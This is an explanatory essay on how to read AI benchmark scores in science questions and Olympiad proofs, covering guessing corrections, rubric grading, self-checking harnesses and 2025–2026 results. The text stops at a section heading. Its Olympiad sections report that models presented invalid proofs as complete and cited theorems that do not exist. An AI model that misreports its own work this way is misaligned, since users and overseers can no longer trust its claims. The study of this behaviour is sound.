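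The researchers ran 18 models six times on each question, without tools. From these runs they estimated the chance that a model would give 16 correct answers in a row, answering each of the four questions in a family four times. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on this stricter measure, on which GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual results are better because models tend to miss the same questions repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case, with 97.8% accuracy on one try and a 97.5% chance of getting the same question right four times in a row. It fails about a dozen questions almost every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model never got right, and half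 from questions that it got right only sometimes.

The test is less informative about how models compare with people. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least three of four people solved it, and those people were right 90.8% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Nobody measured how people would do on repeats and variants, so the models' 86% can't be compared with a human score. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had failed, so the questions are not a sample of everyday requests.

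Visual mistakes, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models. An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge put the share at 72%. Images appear in 58% of the questions, which explains some of this. But the models also did worse on families with images and gained less there from more reasoning. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the strict measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

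## Interpreting scores on science questions

A model can answer a science question correctly by reasoning, remembering the answer, finding it online or guessing, and it gets the same mark in each case. To interpret a score as evidence about reasoning, one has to estimate how much of it came from memory, search and guessing.

### Correcting a multiple-choice score for guessing

Suppose a solver knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random among m options on the rest. The expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/m. Solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

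k = (s − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

On a four-option test, correcting for guessing turns a score of 40% into (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75, or 20%. The table applies this correction to three GPQA scores that Artificial Analysis lists. The human scores come from the larger GPQA set, and the model's score comes from the Diamond subset.

| Solver | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled non-experts with web access | 34% | 12% |
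| Experts in the field | 65% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 95.1% |

The correction for guessing reduces low scores the most. The experts' score was about twice the non-experts' before the correction and more than four times as high afterward. On a four-option test, the correction also widens the margin of error by a third, because it divides every difference between scores by 0.75.

The formula assumes that a solver either knows the answer or guesses at random among all four options. A solver who can always rule out two options, but never choose between the other two, will score 50% on average. The formula corrects this to 33%, even though the solver never knew an answer. A solver who falls for tempting wrong options can score below 25%, which makes the corrected score negative.

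The options can also give away the answer. A test builder can check for this by hiding the questions and showing a model only the options. If the model gets 40% on a four-option test, where guessing would get about 25%, the options contain clues. For example, the right option may be longer or more carefully worded. The result shows that part of the score is available without any science, though it doesn't prove that the model relies on those clues when it can see the question.

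Answer options can reduce the work a question requires even when they contain no such clues. In the GPQA question about the lifetimes of two quantum states, neighbouring options differ by a factor of ten or more, so a rough estimate is enough to pick the right one. Phan and colleagues encouraged question writers for Humanity's Last Exam to revise a draft question when a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, for instance by changing the number of options.

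### What Humanity's Last Exam contains

Guessing earns little on Humanity's Last Exam. Only 24% of its questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each, and the rest require an exact short answer. Someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and left the others blank would score at most about 5%.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the exam's paper, describes how the organisers built the exam. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes. They tested each draft question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 questions passed,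 from more than 70,000 attempts.

Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the questions and suggested changes, which reduced the pool to about 6,000 candidates. In a second round, the organisers and trained reviewers chose the final questions, of which 2,500 are public. The organisers kept others private to check whether models had been tuned to the public ones. They also looked for questions that models could answer only with web search, and removed those that were easy to find online.

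Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, while physics, chemistry, biology and medicine together make up 27%. The overall score therefore reflects mathematics more than science. The rest includes computer science, engineering, the humanities and a mixed category.

The questions also differ in what they require. Phan and colleagues told reviewers to look for graduate-level questions, but allowed some trivia, riddles and chess problems if they were hard enough. They excluded questions that called for a proof or an explanation, because an automatic grader could not mark the answers. In one published sample, the solver must say how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, which requires knowing the anatomy and deriving almost nothing.

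Another sample question needs hardly any specialist knowledge. Two tokens sit at the ends of an edge in a graph. At each step, a randomly chosen token moves to a random neighbour of the other token's vertex. The solver has to pick the class of graphs for which the process always settles into a state where every placement of the tokens is equally likely.

Each move is exactly as likely as its reverse, so a uniform distribution, once reached, never changes. The process can fail only if some placements are unreachable. This happens in a disconnected graph, because the tokens cannot leave the part they start in. It also happens in a bipartite graph, where the vertices form two groups and edges run only between the groups. There, each token stays in its own group. So the answer is the connected graphs that are not bipartite.

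Many questions need both a fact and an inference. Stanford's AIMS Lab has collected answers from 19 models to 1,792 of the questions in the exam by Phan and colleagues. One question is about which of six actors appeared in the same television series between 2017 and 2022. Grok 4 found four links between the actors and reasoned correctly that those links formed no loop. Its answer was wrong because it had missed a fifth link, which completes a loop among three of the actors. Gemini 3 Pro included that link and got the question right.

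### Scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Scores from before and after the exam's release should be interpreted separately. The organisers selected questions that GPT-4o and o1 had failed, which partly explains those models' low scores. Developers of later models had access to the public questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports the scores below, which are for the full exam.

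| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% |
| o1 | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored no better than a model could by guessing. According to the paper, small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

In early 2025, Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year. This was somewhat optimistic for models without tools. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 40.4% when Zhai and colleagues tested it on the original text-only questions. In 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5% on the 2,158 text-only questions in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, with one attempt at each.

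Tools add several points to a model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, by Phan and colleagues, the tracking website AI Stats lists 54.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 with tools. Another tracker, There's An AI For That, lists 46.9% for the same model without mentioning tools. Both figures come from Anthropic, the model's developer. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported 64.5% with tools, nine points above Artificial Analysis' figure, but the two runs had different evaluators and probably different questions. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* attributes widespread confusion about the record to leaderboards that leave out tool use or mix full-exam scores with text-only ones.

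The best scores with tools have barely changed since the spring of 2026. Anthropic reported 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview in April, and Claude Fable 5.1 later scored 65.0%. Models have less left to learn than the full remaining 35 points, because some of the answer keys are wrong.

The early results by subject show where scores first rose. The table gives the text-only scores that Phan and colleagues published.

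| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.3% | 7.4% | 18.6% |
| Physics | 1.5% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Biology and medicine | 5.0% | 8.1% | 10.0% |
| Chemistry | 2.0% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| Computer science and AI | 0.9% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Humanities | 2.6% | 8.8% | 5.2% |

OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, more than doubled o1's scores in mathematics and physics but did no better in chemistry, computer science or the humanities. The organisers had filtered the questions against o1 but not o3-mini, which gave o3-mini an advantage. That advantage should have appeared in every subject, so it doesn't easily explain why only two showed large gains. A likelier explanation is that a larger share of the questions in mathematics and physics than in the other subjects can be answered with better reasoning alone.

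The evidence is stronger for mathematics, which has roughly 1,000 questions, than for the smaller subjects. In the humanities, o3-mini's lower score could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model that the organisers had not used as a filter, showed a different pattern, scoring 9.1% in mathematics and 10.4% in the humanities, so training a model to reason did not always raise the mathematics score first.

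### Tests that resemble research

When a long scientific problem is graded only on a short final answer, a nearly complete solution earns no credit. To give partial credit, test builders have tried grading the solution against a list of criteria, called a rubric, and dividing the problem into parts that a program can check.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI benchmark, has two sets of questions. The Olympiad set has 100 public short-answer questions, which 42 former medallists and national coaches helped to write. The Research set, which is graded with rubrics, has 60 public tasks written by 45 scientists, with 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology. Each task is meant to resemble part of a research project and to take a researcher at least three to five hours.

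In one physics task, the solver must derive how the frequency of a wave in a magnetised plasma depends on its wavelength. The rubric gives one point each for restricting the analysis to the first two harmonics, giving the correct general formula, and simplifying it for a cold plasma. GPT-5 grades the solutions. Each rubric totals ten points, and a solution needs seven to pass.

GPT-5.2 had the best overall results in January 2026. It answered 77% of the Olympiad questions correctly, one point more than Gemini 3 Pro, and passed 25% of the Research tasks, the same share as the older GPT-5. The team had discarded or rewritten draft questions that OpenAI's own models answered well, so both sets may be unusually hard for those models.

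The pass mark makes the 25% hard to interpret. Suppose a model's rubric scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Average rubric score | Share of solutions with at least 7 points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 8 | 75% |

A model that passes a quarter of the tasks could be earning an average of six of the ten available points. Raising that average to seven would then double its pass rate. Publishing the average alongside the pass rate, an option Wang and colleagues mention, would show how much of the change came from the threshold.

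Under a rubric, a solution can get seven points even if its final result is wrong, and a valid but unusual solution can lose points for leaving out an equation that the rubric requires. With only 60 tasks, scores also depend on which tasks are in the set, which could shift a score of 25% by as much as 11 points either way. The team averaged over 30 runs, but that doesn't remove this uncertainty.

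CritPt is a physics benchmark made up of parts that a program can check. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025) describes 71 challenges and 190 smaller checkpoints. Most relate to the contributors' own publications, but the problems themselves are unpublished. Epoch AI compares the challenges to entry-level research projects and reports that experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each one. Answers are lists of numbers, formulas or Python functions, so a guess is very unlikely to be correct.

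Early scores on CritPt were low. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model of late 2025, led with 11.6%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4.6%, while several models solved nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads in Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* with 35.7%, about three times GPT-5.2's score, but it still fails almost two-thirds of the challenges.

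As with 20-step proofs, all-or-nothing grading can exaggerate both the low starting score and the later rise. If each challenge had three independent parts and a model had to get all of them right, a score of 11.6% would correspond to 49% accuracy on each part, and 35.7% to 71%. The score on whole challenges would have tripled while accuracy on the parts rose by less than half. Checkpoint scores are useful because they show whether a model fails at one stage or many.

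Another way to find a model's limit is to test it on problems from many levels. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) has problems ranging from advanced undergraduate work to research, with the harder ones mainly in high-energy physics and cosmology. Results by level are more informative than the total score, since two models with the same total can fail at different levels. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can solve theoretical-physics problems autonomously.

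*ScienceArena* (2026) gives partial credit and, unlike FrontierScience, compares models with humans. It uses recent Olympiad exams in physics, chemistry and biology, with the official marking schemes and the scores that earned human contestants medals. On two exams that experts also marked, its AI judge's totals were within one point of theirs. A medal-level score therefore has a known human equivalent, although the exams are for school students.

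### Separating knowledge from reasoning

Some researchers think science-question scores mostly measure knowledge. Wang and colleagues argue that GPQA and similar tests largely test whether a model can retrieve or recognize well-known concepts. On this view, a model trained on most of the scientific literature can do well by matching a question to something in that literature.

A newly written question can still be answered by recall, as one of FrontierScience's own samples shows. The solver must find where a small mass can stay at rest relative to two larger bodies that orbit each other, on the far side of the heavier one. The answer is the standard approximation for the third Lagrange point, −R(1 + 5α/12), where R is the distance between the two bodies and α is the lighter one's share of their combined mass. A solver can derive it by balancing gravity against the centrifugal force and dropping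 small terms, or can simply recall the formula. A grader who sees only the answer cannot tell which method the solver used.

The opposing view is that unfamiliar expert questions need both knowledge and reasoning. Another FrontierScience sample question describes cells treated with a drug that inhibits the enzyme topoisomerase I. The cells produce a shorter version of a gene's RNA than expected from the gene's sequence, but most of the RNA returns to the expected length when they also get a second drug, trichostatin A. The solver has to name the process behind the change.

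To answer, a solver needs to know that the first drug slows the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and that the second loosens the packing of the DNA, which lets the copying speed up again. Even with these facts, the solver still has to notice that copying speed explains both results.

A total score cannot show whether a gain came from more knowledge or better reasoning. Suppose a solver has the facts a question needs with probability k and draws the right conclusion from them with probability r. If the two are independent, the expected score is k × r. With both at 0.6, the score is 36%, and raising either one to 0.9 gives 54%. An evaluator could separate knowledge from reasoning by adding the necessary facts to each question. If the facts were complete, the new score would estimate r.

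Changing how long a model reasons is a less direct test, but it keeps the model's stored knowledge fixed. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 improved from 67.5% to 77.1% on FrontierScience's Olympiad questions and from 18% to 25% on its Research tasks. Longer reasoning may have produced some of these gains by helping the model recall facts it already had. But the gains understate the role of reasoning, because the model already reasoned at the lower setting. More reasoning does not always help, since OpenAI's o3 did slightly worse on the Research tasks at high effort than at medium.

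*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* offers weaker evidence of the same kind. It reports that accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam rose with response length up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell. But the shorter and longer responses were to different questions, and models tend to write more when a question is hard, so the fall doesn't show that the extra reasoning reduced accuracy.

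Web search changes the available knowledge instead, but it is a poor way to measure k on these tests, because Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that were easy to look up and the tools in developers' runs can include more than search. Access to facts is often not enough for people either. In GPQA, skilled non-experts who could search the web still reached only 12% after the correction for guessing. They may have lacked the background to know what to search for, or to use what they found.

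The errors also suggest that these tests measure a mixture of recall and reasoning, rather than recall alone. Wang and colleagues found faulty logic, poor understanding of specialised concepts, calculation mistakes and factual errors in models' FrontierScience responses. Nobody has established how much of any score comes from reasoning, though. Low scores are even harder to interpret, because a model loses the same mark for a missing fact, a bad inference or an error in the answer key.

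### Scientific work outside the tests

In all these tests, someone else has chosen the question, whereas a researcher has to decide which question is worth asking and whether it has an answer. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) calls the abilities the tests measure demanding prerequisites for research, but notes that the expected result is available when the authors write the task. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) adds that most such benchmarks grade only a final answer or a program.

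The question about the two drugs shows how much a test can leave out. Its author chose the drugs, ran or imagined the experiment and reported the results. The second treatment also left a faint trace of the shorter RNA. A biologist running the experiment would have to decide whether that trace was real, whether the drugs had other effects, and which control experiment to run next. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that FrontierScience doesn't test proposing new hypotheses or doing laboratory work, and that it uses only text.

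Newer benchmarks cover some of this work. Two that *OpenProblemBench* reviews are FIRE-Bench, which has systems rediscover established findings, and TruthInsightBench, which grades how well the evidence supports a system's claims. It is easier to test how well a system judges evidence than how well it chooses a question, because graders can check its judgments against published studies.

A high score would be better evidence of scientific usefulness if higher-scoring models also helped scientists more. The papers on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierScience do not test whether they do. According to the *Nature* paper on Humanity's Last Exam, high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not by itself suggest an ability to do autonomous research. FrontierScience has no human scores, so it is unknown how many of its research tasks a scientist from a neighbouring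 field would pass.

Hong's trial of six models on Epoch AI's own work comes closer to testing usefulness, but it covered only one organisation, which studies AI. A chemistry or biology laboratory might find the same models more useful or less.

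## Interpreting low scores on Olympiad proofs

Olympiad graders read the whole argument, so their marks are more direct evidence about reasoning than scores on science questions. A high mark means that a grader checked the proof and found it sound. A low mark is harder to interpret, because a model that couldn't start the problem and a model that skipped a step it could have justified may both score near zero. Leading models' marks rose from very low in early 2025 to nearly perfect in 2026, and the results in between help explain the low ones.

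### The 2025 USA Olympiad

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, starting within hours of their release. Each model attempted every problem four times. The researchers told the models to show all the steps and warned that merely stating the result would not be enough. The four judges had all been on a national Olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them marked each solution out of seven, giving partial credit for significant progress.

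The six models in the first round, including o1-pro, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, all scored below 5%. The researchers later added five models, four of which did better. The table gives average points for those four and two of the original six.

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 4 | All six problems (of 42) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 | 25% |
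| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 | 22% |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5% |
| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2% |

Problems 1 and 4 were the easiest. No model averaged more than 0.6 points out of 7 on the other four. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 25% is the best score from a model that was available before the problems became public. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 came out two months after the contest, so its training data could have included published solutions.

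Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when only the final answer counted. In *MathArena*, it scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME, a qualifying contest for the USA Olympiad. The top 1% of human participants scored 84.4%.

Problem 5 shows how a solver can find an answer without being able to prove it. It concerns the sum of the binomial coefficients for some n, each raised to the power k, and asks for which k this sum is divisible by n + 1 for every n. For n = 2, the coefficients are 1, 2 and 1, so the sum is 2 + 2ᵏ, which is divisible by 3 only when k is even. This rules out every odd k. Trying a few even values suggests that they all work, and they do. On a final-answer test, "all even k" would earn full marks. An Olympiad solution must also prove that every even k works for every n, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points on the problem.

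The attempts at Problem 5 also contain two of the clearest mistakes. Alibaba's QwQ worked out that the solution was all even numbers, then gave its final answer as just 2, in a box. Developers often train models to put a short final answer in a box so that a program can find it, and QwQ's output referred to a requirement for a boxed answer that the problem didn't contain. DeepSeek-R1 rejected k = 4 because it calculated the sum for n = 7 as 1,894,391, which is not divisible by 8. The correct sum is 3,395,016, which is. (The coefficients for n = 7 come in equal pairs, so an odd total could not have been right.)

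Such arithmetic errors were uncommon. The judges recorded the first mistake in each solution, and it was most often faulty logic, as when Claude 3.7 proved a claim for one index and then treated it as proved for all of them. Other solutions relied on unproved assumptions, and o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. Many models tried the same unsuccessful approach in all four attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to cite theorems that don't exist when it could not find a proof. The models almost always presented their solutions as complete. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous proof.

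Petrov and colleagues concluded that current models were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning" and that closing the gap would take substantial advances. They suggested that existing training methods might not be enough for tasks that demand precise logic.

### Scores over the next 16 months

| Contest | Model | Score | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Olympiad, July 2025 | GPT-5, best of 32 attempts | 38% | Human experts |
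| International Olympiad, July 2025 | Gemini Deep Think, unreleased version | 83% | Olympiad coordinators |
| International Olympiad, July 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 83% | Not officially entered |
| USA Olympiad, March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 95% | Three AI models |
| International Olympiad, July 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | 100% | Olympiad organisers |

On the 2025 International Olympiad, the best public model in *MathArena*'s results earned 16 of 42 points, three short of a bronze medal. Two unreleased models, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and one from OpenAI, each earned 35, enough for gold. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Olympiad coordinators marked Gemini Deep Think's solutions by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI announced its model's result itself. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI's model worked in two four-and-a-half-hour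 sessions, without internet access or other tools.

These announcements may make AI systems' overall performance look better than it was. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* notes that AI participation had no formal rules that year. A company with a poor result could stay silent, whereas students' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem.

By the following spring, a public model could write nearly perfect solutions to the USA Olympiad. Enterprise DNA reports scores of 95.24% for GPT-5.4, 74.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6, so models from leading developers still differed widely. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report that they have since retired all their contest tests because of saturation and concerns about contamination. An earlier abstract of the paper gives GPT-5.5's score on the same USA Olympiad as 98%.

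Official graders also awarded full marks to AI in 2026. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu, earned all 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that Huawei also announced a perfect score. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and they had to submit their answers within a time limit. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

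By 2026, an inexpensive system could achieve a gold-level score. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* describes a test on that year's problems in which AI graders marked the proofs without being told which model had written them. A year earlier, the *MathArena* team had spent about $200 to get GPT-5's 24 selected answers.

### Difficulty, strict grading and bluffing

Some of the gap between final-answer and proof scores arises because the proof problems are harder. Epoch AI has placed contest problems on a common ten-point difficulty scale, with AIME problems ranging from 2 to 6 and Olympiad problems from 7 to 9. A model that scores 90% on the AIME and 25% on an Olympiad has therefore faced harder problems as well as a different format.

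Difficulty may explain most of the gap for GPT-5, which scored 69% on the level-6 AIME problems and averaged the same on the three level-7 problems of the 2025 International Olympiad. These figures cover only seven problems, and choosing among 32 attempts raised the Olympiad score. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the March results on Problem 5, where QwQ found the correct set of numbers but did not prove that the set was correct.

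Strict grading explains very little of the low scores. The judges gave partial credit, and many averages were still exactly zero. A more generous judge might turn five points into seven, but would find little to reward in a solution that made no significant progress. Official graders gave Gemini Deep Think 35 points under the normal criteria, so a model could meet that standard. Grading matters more for scores in the middle of the range. On two of the 2025 International Olympiad problems, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were close to full credit.

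The prompt for the USA Olympiad problems did not invite models to admit failure, and Olympiad marking doesn't penalise a wrong proof more than a blank page. These conditions help explain the bluffing but cannot explain the low scores, because admitting failure would have earned no more points. A better prompt can raise the score only if the model finds and repairs the flaws in its proof.

Lemmata's *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader*, from a blog on AI and mathematics, describes a small test of whether models could recognise their failures. The author gave 12 Olympiad problems to Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini and asked them to end an answer with a set sentence if they had not found a complete proof. In a new session, each model reviewed the solutions it had not marked as failures.

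| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proofs | 3 | 1 |
| Failed attempts | 9 | 11 |
| Failures admitted at first | 3 | 5 |
| Further failures found on review | 4 | 1 |
| Failures never recognised | 2 | 5 |

Neither model rejected a correct proof. Asking for an admission had some effect on both, but the review helped Gemini 2.5 Pro much more. The test used 12 problems and one person judged the proofs, so it cannot measure the difference precisely. It suggests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had some ability to judge proofs that its ordinary solutions did not reflect, and that o3-mini had less.

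By 2026, the best models presented invalid proofs as valid much less often. Dekoninck and colleagues asked models to prove statements that recent research had shown to be false. In the August edition of this test, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed a proof. Of these, 77 identified the statement as false and the other 91 stated that the model could not prove it.

A model that is better at mathematics isn't necessarily more honest in this way. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 83.0% on the team's October set of research-level final-answer questions, compared with 45.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But on the false statements, Gemini scored only 39.8%, while Kimi scored 58.0%. Both scored lower than the 66.7% a model would have got by always saying it could not find a proof.

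### More computation and self-checking

The strongest evidence about the early scores comes from experiments that changed the harness but kept the model the same. In *MathArena*'s test on the 2025 International Olympiad, each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem, then compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament until one was left. One judge looked at some of the unselected solutions and estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection. As with pass@k, the extra attempts help only if the model can recognise a correct one.

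In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had the models revise their solutions as well as choose among them. Their harness first prompts the model for a rigorous solution, or an honest partial one, and then gives it a second round of thinking to improve that solution. Huang and Yang considered Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit of 32,768 thinking tokens too low for a typical problem, and the model almost always used them all in the first round.

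The same model then checks the solution step by step under a different prompt. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, separately from gaps in justification. The model revises its proof and submits it for another check. The harness accepts a proof only after it passes five checks, and can start over if a proof keeps failing.

The five checks make the harness much stricter than a single review. Suppose each check misses a serious flaw 20% of the time and wrongly rejects a sound proof 10% of the time. If the checks were independent, a flawed proof would pass all five about once in 3,000 tries, and a sound one would pass 59% of the time. But the checks are not independent, because the same model may overlook the same flaw repeatedly.

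The table compares three models' scores on the final answers of the 2025 AIME with their results on the 2025 International Olympiad.

| Model | AIME | Olympiad, best of 32 attempts | Olympiad, with checking and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.0% | 38.1% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 31.6% | 5 of 6 problems |
| Grok 4 | 90.8% | 21.4% | 5 of 6 problems |

The best-of-32 figures are the ones Huang and Yang cite; *MathArena* itself lists only 12% for Grok 4. The comparison does not isolate the effect of revision, because Huang and Yang don't say how many times they ran the harness and don't compare its total compute with that of the 32 attempts. Epoch AI noted in August 2025 that nobody had independently verified the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

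An outside group, the MathArena team, later confirmed that the method works by running the published harness with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. The harness raised the model's score from 57.7% to 94.5%, which would have moved it from 92nd place to third among the 434 human participants.

Gemini 2.5 Pro could find and write rigorous proofs in 2025, but seldom did so in one unchecked attempt. Nobody has shown the same for the models that scored below 5% on the USA Olympiad. Huang and Yang did not test their harness on o3-mini or o1-pro. The harness relies on the model to check its own proofs, and o3-mini failed to spot most of its flawed ones, which suggests that the harness would have helped it less.

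### Training that rewarded only answers

Training that rewards final answers can encourage shortcuts, because the reward doesn't depend on the argument. Guessing a pattern from small cases often works on final-answer questions, and Petrov and colleagues found that models also did this in proofs. QwQ's boxed answer of 2 is more direct evidence that habits from this training carried over to proof problems, where they did harm.

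Lemmata's *The Inferences We Make Along the Way* gives an example of a missing skill. Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Olympiad concerns a polynomial P of degree n whose roots are all different and nonzero. For some k smaller than n, every degree-k polynomial that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The solver has to prove that P has a root that is not a real number.

The usual solution begins by reducing the problem to the case n = k + 1. Suppose all of P's roots are real, and let Q be the polynomial with just k + 1 of them as its roots. Every degree-k polynomial that divides Q also divides P, so it has a zero coefficient. Q is then a counterexample of degree k + 1, so the solver only has to show that no such counterexample exists.

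This step is standard in university algebra and much easier than the rest of the solution. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini never found it in dozens of further attempts, even when the prompt asked only for useful observations. When the author suggested the step, o4-mini correctly explained why it was valid. The author tentatively attributes the failure to too little training on proofs, though a better prompt or more attempts might also have worked.

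Shao and colleagues later succeeded by rewarding whole proofs, which supports this explanation, but their model also relied on heavy computation, so training does not account for the whole result. Training on answers may also have caused the lack of rigour, so the two explanations are compatible.

### Whether the 2025 gold medals showed anything new

Greg Burnham argued in Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the 35-point scores revealed little about progress. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates Olympiad problems by difficulty from 5 to 50. He rated that year's problems 5, 15, 15, 20, 25 and 50, and both unreleased models solved all but the one rated 50. An Olympiad usually has two hard problems, but this one had a single extremely hard one. Only six of the 630 contestants solved it completely, according to Simon Willison.

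AI systems had already solved problems harder than the other five. Gemini Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the USA Olympiad, and AlphaProof, a Google system that writes formal proofs, had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so its results could not show whether the new models had surpassed either level. Similar gaps in difficulty affect AIME scores.

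Burnham also read the solutions and found mostly familiar methods. Problem 3, the hardest the models solved, gives a divisibility condition that holds for every pair of positive integers, and a solver who tries prime numbers soon makes progress. On Problem 1, a person can see that removing one line leaves a smaller version of the same triangle, but the models used paragraphs of algebra to reach that conclusion. Burnham credited the models with greater reliability because they produced five proofs without a logical gap, with only one submission per problem.

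Burnham's argument is convincing about the hardest problems models could solve, but reliability matters most for interpreting the low scores from March. Petrov and colleagues had found that models made unjustified leaps even on easy problems. The gold-level results showed that language models could avoid such leaps in ordinary mathematical prose, without a proof checker.

Burnham's objection about difficulty no longer holds for the 2026 results. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the USA Olympiad, or 40 of 42 points, so it must have averaged at least 5 out of 7 on every problem, including the hardest. The International Olympiad also seems to have been a better test in 2026 than in 2025. The gold-medal cutoff fell from 35 points in 2025, when strong students could solve five problems, to 29 in 2026. This suggests that more than one of the 2026 problems was hard for strong students, and dots-note-3.0 solved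 them all.

The scores alone don't resolve the objection about familiar methods. On the geometry problem of the 2025 USA Olympiad, nine of the models' 44 solutions were correct, and all nine used lengthy algebra and no geometric insight. These proofs were valid and deserved their marks, but a model could earn a perfect score using only proofs like them. Someone would have to read the 2026 solutions as closely as Burnham read the 2025 ones to find out whether the models needed new ideas.

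### What a low score justified in 2025

The March results gave good reason to distrust any Olympiad-level proof that a model wrote in one attempt. The seven weakest models produced 168 solutions. Nearly all were presented as successful, but only one, by Grok 3, earned full marks. The results also showed that a high AIME score was poor evidence that a model could write proofs. Both conclusions were about models as people ordinarily used them, and the later harness experiments don't contradict either conclusion.

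The scores did not show what the same models could do with more time and a way to check their work. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with Huang and Yang's harness show how wrong a conclusion about that could be. A score near zero also could not show how long the next improvement would take. Petrov and colleagues were right that models needed to improve, but "far from capable" was a poor guide to how soon they would. Within four months of the USA Olympiad, two unreleased models had reached gold-medal level.

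Anyone who sees a similarly low proof score today can easily test some of these explanations. Marks for each problem show whether the model fails on every problem or only on those above a certain difficulty. Running the same model again with several rounds of checking and revision shows how much of the lost score it can recover on its own. If the score barely changes and the model keeps approving flawed proofs, it becomes much more likely that the model lacks mathematical judgement.

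## Grading proofs by experts, by AI models and by proof checkers

A proof score depends on the grader as well as on the model. Human reviewers gave Claude Opus 4.6's solutions to the 2026 USA Olympiad 47% of the points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same solutions 66%. Experts set the usual standard, but they are slow and sometimes miss errors. AI judges cost far less but tend to be lenient. A proof checker such as Lean rejects invalid proofs, but the model must first write its argument in a formal language.

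### Expert graders

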